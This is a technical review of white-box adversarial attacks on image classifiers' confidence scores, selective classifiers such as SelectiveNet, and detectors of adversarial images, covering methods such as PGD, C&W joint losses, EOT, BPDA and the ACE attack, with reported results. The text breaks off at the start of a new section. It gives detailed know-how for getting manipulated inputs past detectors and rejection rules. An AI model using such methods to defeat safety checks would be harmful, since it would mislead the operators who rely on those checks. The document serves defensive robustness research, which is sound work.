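# White-box attacks on learned confidence and quality estimators in adversarial defences

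## Confidence scores, rejection rules and white-box attackers

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning system computes for one of its own outputs, and it should be higher when the output is more likely to be right. A program that sorts medical scans can use the score to refer doubtful cases to a doctor, and a driving system can use it to return control to the driver. Such systems apply a selection rule to the score to accept the output, reject it, defer to someone else or pick one of several candidates. Some designers also use the score as a defence, reasoning that a manipulated input will lower the model's confidence and can be detected that way.

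However, the score also comes from a neural network, so a small, well-chosen change to the input can alter it just as it can alter the answer. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and finds this change using gradients, the derivatives of the score with respect to each part of the input.

### Where the score comes from

A classifier assigns an input x, such as an image, to one of K classes. Its layers compute K real numbers z₁, …, z_K, the logits, one for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

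pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier outputs the class with the largest p. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Raising the first logit to 6 increases its class's probability to 0.98. The exponential grows fast, so modest changes in the logits produce large changes in apparent certainty.

The confidence score that is easiest to compute is the largest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. They used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower value means that wrong answers tend to score higher. The top probability reached 0.97 on MNIST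 (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and 0.87 on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of picture in a hundred classes). But it was a poor estimate of the actual chance of being right. Wrong answers on MNIST had an average top probability of 86%, and random noise got 91% from the digit classifier. A rule that only compares scores can still use the top probability, because it needs only their order. The top probability remains the usual choice. For example, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses it to decide which predictions to defer.

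Uncertainty can also be estimated from disagreement among several predictions for the same input. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on after training. They ran the same input through the network T times with different units off, averaged the outputs and used their variance as a measure of uncertainty. They argued that a single pass with fixed weights can give a softmax output close to 1 for a point far from all the training data, where the data do little to determine what the function should be. A deep ensemble measures disagreement among separate networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained M networks (5 by default) from different random starting weights and averaged their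 class probabilities.

Extra forward passes do not always improve how a confidence score ranks inputs. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used each score to select the 60% of ImageNet photographs on which a classifier would answer. The error rate on the selected photographs was 10% with the top softmax probability and more than 20% with the dropout variance, which requires the extra passes.

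The remaining option is to train an auxiliary head, an extra output layer or small network attached to the main predictor, to produce the score. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) built one called ConfidNet in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*. They objected that the top probability is the largest by construction, so even errors tend to score high, and they preferred the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. With K classes, the answer is right if this probability exceeds 1/2, because no other class can have a higher one, and wrong if it falls below 1/K, because some other class must. Between those limits there is no guarantee, though they found little overlap between right and wrong answers in practice.

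Nobody knows the true class when the system is in use, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability. It takes the features from the classifier's last layer but one, passes them through five further layers and outputs a number ĉ(x) between 0 and 1. Training minimises the mean of

(ĉ(xᵢ) − p(yᵢ | xᵢ))²

over the training examples, where yᵢ is the true class of xᵢ, while the classifier's own weights stay fixed. ConfidNet beat the top probability in every setting Corbière and colleagues tried. Such a head can only learn about mistakes from the mistakes in its training data, though, and *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) points out that a classifier with high training accuracy leaves few or none to learn from. Other designs, SelectiveNet among them, train the head together with the classifier.

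### Accepting and rejecting

A selective classifier is a classifier f that may decline to answer. In the usual construction it compares a confidence score κ(x) with a threshold θ, returns f(x) when κ(x) ≥ θ, and otherwise rejects the input. Two numbers describe its behaviour on a set of n labelled inputs:

coverage = accepted answers / n

selective risk = accepted wrong answers / accepted answers

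Raising θ lowers the coverage and, if the score ranks well, also lowers the selective risk. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018), a CIFAR-100 network misclassified about 29% of all test images but only about 6% of the half on which it was most confident.

An operator can either cap risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as separate problems. For the first, Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a procedure that uses a labelled sample to choose a threshold and compute an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted inputs. On CIFAR-10, with a target error rate of 1% and a permitted failure probability of 0.001, the resulting classifier answered 79% of fresh test images and erred on 0.92% of those. The proof assumes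 that later inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample, so the bound is not guaranteed for inputs constructed to defeat the rule.

Because thresholds differ between applications, researchers often compare scores over all of them at once. The standard summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which Geifman and colleagues defined as the selective risk averaged over all coverages. With the answers sorted from the highest score to the lowest, this amounts to

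AURC = (1/n) Σₖ (wrong answers among the top k) / k, for k = 1, …, n

A lower AURC is better. A score that ranks at random has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, uses this value as its baseline. The AUROC measures only the ranking, while the AURC also depends on the error rate.

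### Ten inputs and one swap

Suppose a classifier answers ten inputs with scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.83, 0.74, 0.68, 0.61 and 0.52. The answers with scores of 0.74 and 0.52 are wrong, and the other eight are correct. A threshold of 0.80 accepts the top six, all of them correct. Now suppose an attacker, without changing any of the answers, lowers the score of the correct answer at 0.97 to 0.74 and raises the score of the wrong answer at 0.74 to 0.97.

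| Measure | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all ten | 80% | 80% |
| Coverage at threshold 0.80 | 60% | 60% |
| Selective risk | 0% | 16.7% |
| AURC | 0.058 | 0.203 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.563 |

One in six accepted answers is now wrong, and a correct answer has been rejected. An operator who monitored only accuracy and coverage would notice no difference. The score's AURC is now no better than that of a random ordering, which has an expected value of 0.2.

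That jump is partly due to the metric. If the wrong answer had received the top score of 0.99, the AURC would have reached 0.303, although the AUROC would have fallen only from 0.563 to 0.5. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticise the AURC for this in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. On CIFAR-10, they found that it rated one method worse than another, despite that method's higher accuracy and better ranking, because of a few very confident errors, several of them on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all n inputs at every threshold. In the ten-input example, it rises from 0.05 to 0.10 with the swap, and to 0.11 if the error has the top score. A large rise in AURC under attack may therefore come from a handful of inputs, but those are the inputs that harm a user who acts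 only on the most confident answers.

### What the attacker knows and may change

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send queries, and grey-box attackers fall in between. For attacks on confidence scores, the most important knowledge is the weights of every part, including the auxiliary head, because they let the attacker compute gradients through the whole system. NIST acknowledges that assuming full knowledge is very strong, but justifies it as a test against the worst case. Such a test is useful because a defence that relies on a secret design may fail once the design leaks.

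The attacker may alter the input only within a perturbation budget ε. For images, ε is commonly a limit on the change to each pixel value. With ε = 8/255, a pixel at brightness 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108, a change people will rarely notice.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to spend the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

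xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here L is the classifier's loss, which is large when the true class y gets a low probability, and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, up or down, for each pixel, and the attacker moves every pixel by the step size α in that direction. If a pixel has changed by more than ε from its original value, the projection Π brings it back within that limit. The attacker then repeats these steps. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

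The loss has many local peaks, so PGD might stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better. They could not exclude isolated higher peaks, so a failed PGD attack is evidence of robustness but not proof.

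Turning PGD against a confidence score requires only a different objective. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, state it for an uncertainty estimate U, which is high where confidence is low:

minimise γ · U(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Setting γ = 1 gives an overconfidence attack and γ = −1 an underconfidence attack. For dropout and ensembles, U is computed from a set of predictions, so random passes alone do not prevent an attack on the score. Poisoned training data and malicious deletion requests are a different threat and are not covered here. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used such deletion requests to shift a model's confidence in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*.

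### Three things an attacker may want

The most familiar aim is to make the rule accept a wrong answer. An attacker can do this with a single perturbation that changes the answer while keeping the score above the threshold, as adaptive attacks on detectors of manipulated images do. If the classifier is already wrong about the input, the attacker only needs to raise the score. Ledda and colleagues class the overconfidence attack as a violation of integrity and give the example of a camera system that counts crowds for the police. The system undercounts in bad light, and a falsely low uncertainty would lead officers to trust the count.

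An attacker may instead want the system to reject correct answers. Ledda and colleagues call this a threat to availability. If software marks every tumour outline as doubtful, a doctor must recheck them all and may soon stop using it. The attack only has to push the confidence score below the threshold; it does not have to make any answer wrong. When the score is the top softmax probability, that means moving the input towards the boundary between two classes, without having to cross it.

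The third aim is to reverse the confidence ranking without changing any answer, as in the ten-input swap, but on as many inputs as possible. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lower the scores of right answers, raise those of wrong ones, and shrink any perturbation that would change the label. The attack can partly succeed, since even one wrong answer that moves above a right one does some damage. The attacker has to know which answers are right, or have a second model accurate enough to substitute for the true labels. The other two aims do not always require this information.

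## Detectors of adversarial images

An ordinary attack often makes a classifier very confident in the wrong answer, so a rule that rejects images with low softmax confidence lets the attacked image through. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, attacking only the classifier, and measured how well the top probability separates clean images from attacked ones. The AUROC was 0.37 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.02 at 8/255, where attacked images almost always had higher confidence than clean ones.

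By 2017, researchers knew that an attacker can control softmax confidence. They had also spent several years trying to build classifiers that label manipulated images correctly, with little success. Many turned to recognising and rejecting such images, which looked easier. The detector's output then serves as the confidence score, and its threshold is the selection rule. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) justified this change in *SafetyNet* by arguing that images have so many dimensions that training on manipulated examples would take an unreasonable amount of data. They distinguished a Type I attack, which only has to fool the classifier, from a Type II attack, which also has to get past the detector.

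### What the detectors looked for

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detection. Three used a neural network trained to detect adversarial images. Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an extra output class for such images, Gong and colleagues trained a separate network on the images, and Metzen and colleagues attached an auxiliary head to the classifier's inner layers.

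Other detectors relied on statistics. Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which describes an image by directions ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Manipulated digits had unusually large weights on the last directions, along which the training images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always exactly zero until an attack changes them. They found no difference on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

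Feinman and colleagues looked instead at the features h(x) in the classifier's last hidden layer. They computed a kernel density, which is high when these features lie close to those of training images with the same label:

KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σₛ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

Here Xₜ is the set of training images of the predicted class t, the sum runs over its members s, and σ sets how quickly an image's contribution falls with distance. The detector rejects images with a low density. This worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the manipulated image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases, even though the attacker had not tried to raise it.

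A second detector by Feinman and colleagues used the dropout variance described earlier. Carlini and Wagner computed it from 30 passes per image. On MNIST, rejecting images with high variance caught 96% of the adversarial examples from two weak attacks, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

### One loss for two targets

PGD spends a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner used an attack of their own, usually called C&W, that looks for the smallest change that works. For a wrong class t that the attacker wants, it solves

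minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′) over x′

ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z are the logits. The loss ℓ falls until the logit of class t leads all the others by κ, after which the attack only tries to shrink the change. A binary search finds the constant c that balances the two aims.

To attack a detector as well, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ_pass(x′) )

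The first penalty pushes the image towards the wrong label, and the second pushes it towards a passing detector score. For the kernel density detector, the second penalty is ℓ_pass(x′) = max(−log KDE(x′) − m, 0), where m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. It reaches zero once the manipulated image has a higher estimated density than half of the training images. The attack first finds an image that fools the classifier, then continues from there until the image also passes the detector.

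For a network detector they folded both models into one. Let Z_D(x) be the detector's output, positive when it judges the image to be manipulated. The combined classifier G keeps the N original logits and adds one more:

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

If the largest original logit is 4, a detector output of 0.5 makes the extra logit 6, so G assigns the image to the "manipulated" class. An output of −0.5 makes the extra logit 2, so G keeps the classifier's prediction. Any image that G assigns to a wrong class other than "manipulated" therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector, and the standard attack can run on G without modification.

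The table gives the detection rate when the C&W attack did not account for the detector. It also gives the mean distortion (the straight-line distance between the original and manipulated images) before and after the attacker took the detector into account.

| Detector | Images | Caught if ignored | Distortion, undefended | Distortion, both fooled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.10 |
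| Separate network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.13 |
| Head on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.34 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | detected, no rate given | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.86 |
| Dropout variance | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.80 |
| Dropout variance | CIFAR-10 | 95% | – | 1.1 | about 5 |

The attack succeeded every time against the first two detectors and 98% of the time against dropout. Carlini and Wagner gave no rate for the other two but reported both as broken. Networks trained to spot attacks were the least effective kind of detector. An attacker who can fool one network can usually fool two, and a later proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification gives a theoretical reason to expect this. To attack the extra-class design without using its weights, Carlini and Wagner trained a copy on different data and attacked the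 copy. This fooled the original 98% of the time, with only 4% more distortion than the same procedure needed on an undefended model.

Dropout forced the attacker to distort images the most overall. Kernel density required slightly more distortion than dropout on the digits, enough for people to begin to notice it, but was useless on CIFAR-10. Dropout multiplied the distortion on CIFAR-10 by about five, although the altered images still looked the same as the originals to people.

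The first joint attack on dropout failed. The detector still caught 60% of the images, and the defence would have seemed fairly strong if testing had stopped there. Carlini and Wagner explained that the variance is computed from softmax probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude between inputs, so no single constant c could balance the terms of the loss. They then dropped the variance term, fixed K networks, each with a different random set of units off, and minimised the sum of the ordinary losses ℓ over all of them. If all K networks assign the same wrong class with high confidence, new random passes will probably agree too, and the variance will be small. The attack needed larger distortions because the images had to fool networks that the attacker had never seen.

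### Steps without a useful gradient

Summing over random networks is an example of a general technique called expectation over transformation, or EOT. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write it as

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

where r stands for the defence's random choices. The attacker draws n sets of choices, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average. This has to happen at every step of the attack. Averaging several finished attacks, each of which failed on its own, rarely helps.

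Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Attackers can handle such steps with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real step when computing the output but replaces it with a smooth function g of similar effect when computing the gradient. For JPEG, g(x) = x is often good enough because a compressed image looks much like the original. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but PGD can still use it if its direction tends to help the attack.

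SafetyNet depended on attackers having no usable gradients. Lu and colleagues thresholded the activations in a late layer to obtain a discrete code, then compared the code with stored examples using a function that is almost flat unless the match is close. They also rejected any image whose second-highest class probability exceeded a quarter of the highest. On CIFAR-10 this confidence rule rejected 7% of clean images and between 44% and 63% of Type II examples, which came from attacks on both the classifier and the detector. An attacker who also included the probability ratio in the loss might have done better.

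Hidden gradients gave other defences little protection. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018, found that seven relied on obscured gradients, and broke all seven.

### A detector that measured robustness to noise

In 2019 Roth and colleagues proposed a detector based on the idea that a manipulated image is more fragile than a natural one. The detector adds random noise η to the image many times and compares the logits with and without it. For the predicted class y and any other class i, Tramèr and colleagues split the statistic into two parts:

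s₁ + s₂ = E[ z(x+η)ᵢ − z(x+η)ᵧ ] + ( z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ )

The term s₂ is the lead of the predicted class on the clean input, and s₁ is the negative of its average lead under noise, so their sum is how much the noise reduces that lead. The detector rejects the image if this sum exceeds a threshold for any class i. The invented numbers below illustrate how different attacks behave.

| Image | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average lead with noise (−s₁) | Statistic |
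|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD example | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| C&W example | 0.2 | −3 | 3.2 |
| Example with matched logits | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, which gives the wrong label an abnormally large lead over the others. The C&W attack stops just across the boundary, where a little noise is enough to change the label back. The detector caught both attacks because each produced a different anomaly. Roth and colleagues had also tried combining PGD with EOT, but this only made the wrong label more resistant to noise and did not remove its excessive lead.

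Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a natural image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

which gives the manipulated image the same logits, and so the same confidence, as a natural one. The defence's original evaluation had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the examples when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. Applying EOT to the same matching objective also made the logits behave naturally under noise. Detection then fell to 0%, below the rate of false alarms on untouched images. Tramèr and colleagues expected logit matching to be less effective on adversarially trained classifiers, whose logits are harder to move to those of another class, and they left that combination open.

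Hu and colleagues' detector required an image's prediction to be stable under noise and the image to lie within a few gradient steps of a different label. The second condition should exclude images that the model classifies with very high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues generated a manipulated image that the model classified with high confidence, then ran a binary search along the straight line from it to the original image. The search often found a point that met both conditions.

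### Defences that adjust the image or the model

A later group of defences runs an optimisation on each input before answering. Some use it to purify the image, and others to change the classifier's weights or activations. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10, mostly at a budget of 8/255, and compared their robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images) with that of the underlying classifier alone. None of the five defences built on an already robust classifier improved on it. Four of the nine had less than half the robust accuracy reported in their original papers. The defences took 2 to 518 times as long to answer as the classifier alone.

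The defence by Alfarra and colleagues adjusts only the classifier's confidence. It takes two gradient steps on the image to increase confidence in the label already predicted. This does not change the prediction, apart from rare numerical errors, so wrong answers remain wrong. But high confidence almost everywhere flattens the loss, which leaves PGD little gradient to follow. Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues measured 66.6%, both with and without the defence, using an attack that uses only the predicted labels.

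Hwang and colleagues trained a network to tell attacked images from clean ones, then purified each input by modifying it to lower the network's estimate that it had been attacked. The underlying classifier had a robust accuracy of 49.3%. When Croce and colleagues attacked that classifier alone and passed the resulting images to the purified version, accuracy was 56.0%, an apparent gain. When they attacked the whole system directly, using BPDA for the purification step, accuracy was 43.8%. The result was similar on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, purification raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but the classifier was weak to begin with, and a longer attack reduced accuracy with purification to 25.0%.

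BPDA sometimes needs a better substitute than the identity function. Shi and colleagues' defence purifies an image over several steps. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images, so that the attack pushed every one of those images towards a wrong label. The attack reduced robust accuracy from the reported 51.0% to 3.7%.

### Testing against an attacker aimed at the detector

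Carlini and Wagner concluded from their results that designers must show both that a detector catches existing attacks and that an attacker who knows about it cannot evade it. They recommended building a differentiable function that is smallest when the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the image, and minimising it with a strong iterative attack. They also asked designers to report the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, because a single accuracy figure does not show whether a detector rejects many natural images. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at all of its parts is called an adaptive attack.

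Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They nevertheless got past all thirteen recent defences they examined, most of which came with an adaptive evaluation. The usual fault in those evaluations was a loss that did not measure what the attacker needed.

Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class, using attacks during training. An image passes if the detector for the predicted class accepts it. Their adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes, even if the classifier had predicted a different class. When the two classes differed, the attack used part of its budget on a score that did not affect whether the image passed. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class in advance,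 made the classifier predict it, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected the defence to hold because Yin and colleagues seemed to have done everything right.

Not all detector papers from 2025 and 2026 test against attacks designed to evade the detector. *FeatureLens* (2025) feeds 51 image statistics to a small classifier. Its experimental setup lists FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), PGD, C&W and a set of ready-made adversarial images, none of which is designed to evade a detector. *USAD* (2026) includes a white-box attack that maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, which is another form of the 2017 joint objective. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language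 Models* (2026) also includes an attack that takes the detector into account, and *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) includes four. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) notes that adaptive attackers routinely bypass heuristic detectors and seeks a theoretical guarantee instead.

Following the rule reveals a detector's weaknesses but does not remove them. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a second network to check the classifier's answer, and rejects the image if this verifier gives the predicted class too low a probability. The paper trains the verifier on images made to fool both networks. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, attacks aimed at both networks still got past it 51% to 58% of the time when they could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The simpler confidence-based and feature-based detectors did worse under direct attack.

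When the limit applied to the straight-line distance instead, the bypass rate was 96% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10. The verifier was trained only on attacks with a per-pixel limit, but the size of the limit may matter too. Changing every value in a 32 by 32 colour picture by 8/255 gives a distance of about 1.7, well below the straight-line limit of 3.0. On STL-10's 96 by 96 pictures, at their native size, the same change gives about 5.2, so the straight-line limit was the tighter one there.

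Kalita and Singh's own detector applies six mild changes, such as a slight blur or rotation, and scores how consistently the classifier answers. Against PGD that ignored it, at 2/255, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 where the top probability had 0.37. They then subtracted a penalty for inconsistency, with weight λ, from the attacker's loss:

| Budget | λ | Attacks that changed the label | Detection AUROC |
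|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

More than nine in ten of the images behind the AUROC of 0.05 still had the right label, so evading the detector gained the attacker little. The rows with λ = 1 are more worrying for a defender. At 8/255 the attacker changed 86% of the labels while the AUROC fell to 0.67, not far above chance. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger objectives and do not claim robustness. Their loss adds two competing terms with a fixed weight, much like the first attack on dropout in 2017, and an objective better suited to the detector might more often change the label and evade detection at once.

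## SelectiveNet and other uncertainty estimates, attacked with the label unchanged

The attacks on detectors had to change the label and control the score with the same perturbation. An attacker who only wants the classifier's existing mistakes to be accepted does not need to change any labels, so a smaller perturbation is often enough.

### A selector trained with the classifier

SelectiveNet is an obvious target because its confidence score exists only to decide which inputs to answer. It has three heads on one shared network body (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019). The prediction head f outputs the class. The selector g outputs the confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers only if this score exceeds 0.5. The auxiliary head h also predicts the class but is used only during training.

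The selector has no labels of its own. Training adjusts f and g together to minimise a weighted average of the classification losses ℓᵢ, with the selector's outputs gᵢ as the weights:

risk = Σᵢ gᵢ ℓᵢ / Σᵢ gᵢ

The network could lower its risk by accepting only the easiest images, so the objective adds a penalty of 32 · max(0, c − coverage)², where c is the target coverage and the coverage is the mean of the gᵢ. Suppose four training images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0. Accepting all four gives a risk of 0.9, and rejecting the last one reduces the risk to 0.2 and the coverage to 0.75. There is no penalty if the target is 0.75, but a target of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.72, which brings the total to 0.92, slightly worse than accepting all four.

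The derivative of the risk with respect to gᵢ is (ℓᵢ − risk) / Σⱼ gⱼ, so training raises the selector's output on images whose loss is below the current risk and lowers it on the others, as far as the coverage penalty allows.

The total loss gives equal weight to this objective and to the ordinary classification loss of h on all the training images. Geifman and El-Yaniv explain that without h, the network would concentrate on a fraction c of the images before learning good low-level features, and would overfit to the wrong images.

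On unmodified CIFAR-10 images, a network trained for 70% coverage answered 77% of the test set, so the SelectiveNet paper used unlabelled images to choose a better threshold. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet then misclassified 0.32% of the images it accepted, compared with 0.42% for the top softmax probability and 0.43% for dropout with 100 passes.

### ACE, line by line

Galil and El-Yaniv named their attack ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. It takes an image x with true label y and predicted label ŷ, a confidence score κ and a starting step size ε. With full access to the network, it runs as follows:

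1. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the image and keep only its sign: η = sign(∇ₓ κ(x, ŷ)).
2. If the prediction is right, lower the score with x̃ = x − ε · η. If it is wrong, raise the score with x̃ = x + ε · η.
3. Run the network on x̃. If the label is still ŷ, return x̃.
4. If the label has changed, halve ε and go back to line 2. After 15 failed attempts, return the original image.

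ACE computes the gradient only once, so all 15 attempts lie on a straight line from the original image. Each step is half the size of the previous one, which makes the last 16,384 times smaller than the first. Halving matters mostly for correct predictions, because lowering their score moves the image towards the boundary with another class. Raising the score of an incorrect prediction usually moves the image away from the boundary.

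The largest white-box step in the main experiments was ε = 0.005 for pixel values between 0 and 1. That is about 1.3/255, roughly a sixth of the usual 8/255 budget. Galil and El-Yaniv expected an iterative, PGD-like version of ACE to do more damage.

### Attacking the selector through another output

The attacker can choose which gradient to follow in line 1. Galil and El-Yaniv tried the gradient of SelectiveNet's selector (the direct attack) and the gradient of the softmax score from the prediction head (the indirect attack). In both cases the selector alone decided which answers to accept. The table gives the error rate among accepted CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.005 for two network bodies. The last column, calculated from accuracy and coverage, gives what the rate would be if the selector accepted all the classifier's mistakes.

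| Network body | Coverage | No attack | Direct attack | Indirect attack | All mistakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 77.8% | 0.67% | 7.72% | 8.29% | 8.30% |
| ResNet18 | 64.8% | 0.12% | 7.47% | 7.96% | 7.98% |

Accuracy stayed at 93.54% for VGG16 and 94.83% for ResNet18. Under either attack, VGG16's accepted answers had a higher error rate than the 6.46% it would have had by answering on every test image. The indirect attack got almost every mistake accepted, so no attack that preserves the labels could do much more damage at that coverage. These figures are for coverage held at its value before the attack. An operator with a fixed threshold might notice a fall in coverage, because ACE lowers the scores of the many correct answers.

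Galil and El-Yaniv speculate that the indirect attack did more damage because the softmax score is more directly related to the distance to the decision boundary. The attack also changes the selector's output, probably because both heads use the same features from the shared body, and training lowers the selector's output where the classifier's loss tends to be high. An image that moves towards a class boundary is therefore likely to get a lower selector score as well.

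These results don't show that the selector resists a well-aimed attack. For a very small step, the score's gradient gives the best direction. At ε = 0.0005, the two attacks were level on VGG16, at 1.63%, and the direct attack did slightly better on ResNet18, at 0.59% against 0.56%. The indirect attack did better only at the larger step, where the gradient at the starting image is a poorer guide. An iterative attack on the selector might close the gap.

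Keeping the selector secret would not have helped, which is the more important result for a defender. The attacks in the table's indirect column needed only the shared body and the prediction head.

### ImageNet, ensembles and dropout

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked ordinary ImageNet classifiers that use the top softmax probability as their score. The AURC of EfficientNetB0, multiplied by 1,000, was 69.1 without an attack. It rose to 81.0 at ε = 0.00005, 291.5 at 0.0005 and 553.3 at 0.005, while accuracy stayed at 77.67%. Under the strongest attack, almost all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong.

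Two reference values help to interpret these numbers. A random ordering would score about 223, since the classifier's error rate e is 0.2233. The worst possible ordering puts every mistake above every right answer. The selective risk is then 1 up to a coverage of e, and e divided by the coverage after that, which averages to

worst AURC ≈ e + e · ln(1/e)

For EfficientNetB0, this is about 558 after the same multiplication. The ranking was already worse than random at ε = 0.0005 and nearly the worst possible at ε = 0.005.

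However, a step of 0.0005 is 0.13 of one brightness level. Saving the altered image in 8-bit format would round such a change away, so that result applies to an attacker who can feed numbers directly to the network. A full step of 0.005 would remain after rounding, but some of the halved steps would not.

Ensembles helped more against small perturbations than against larger ones. The table gives AURC × 1,000 for ResNet50 classifiers on ImageNet:

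| Networks averaged | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 |
| 3 | 65.3 | 176.9 | 533.4 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 154.8 | 523.3 |
| 10 | 63.0 | 133.7 | 510.5 |

Using ten networks instead of one halved the AURC at the smaller step but lowered it by only 8% at the larger step, and took ten times the computation.

ACE leaves the label unchanged, so unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout, it does not need to make many random networks output a wrong label. A single pass with dropout switched off was enough to find a damaging perturbation. Galil and El-Yaniv used the entropy of the averaged prediction over 30 passes as MobileNetV2's uncertainty estimate. At ε = 0.005, attacking that entropy directly gave an AURC × 1,000 of 587.6, while the indirect attack, on the softmax score of the single pass, did more damage and gave 622.9. The gap was wider when the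 estimate was the variance over ten passes, with 453.2 for the direct attack and 624.3 for the indirect one. For VGG16 with entropy over ten passes, however, the direct attack did more damage, reaching 521.2 against 408.0.

### Knowing which answers are wrong

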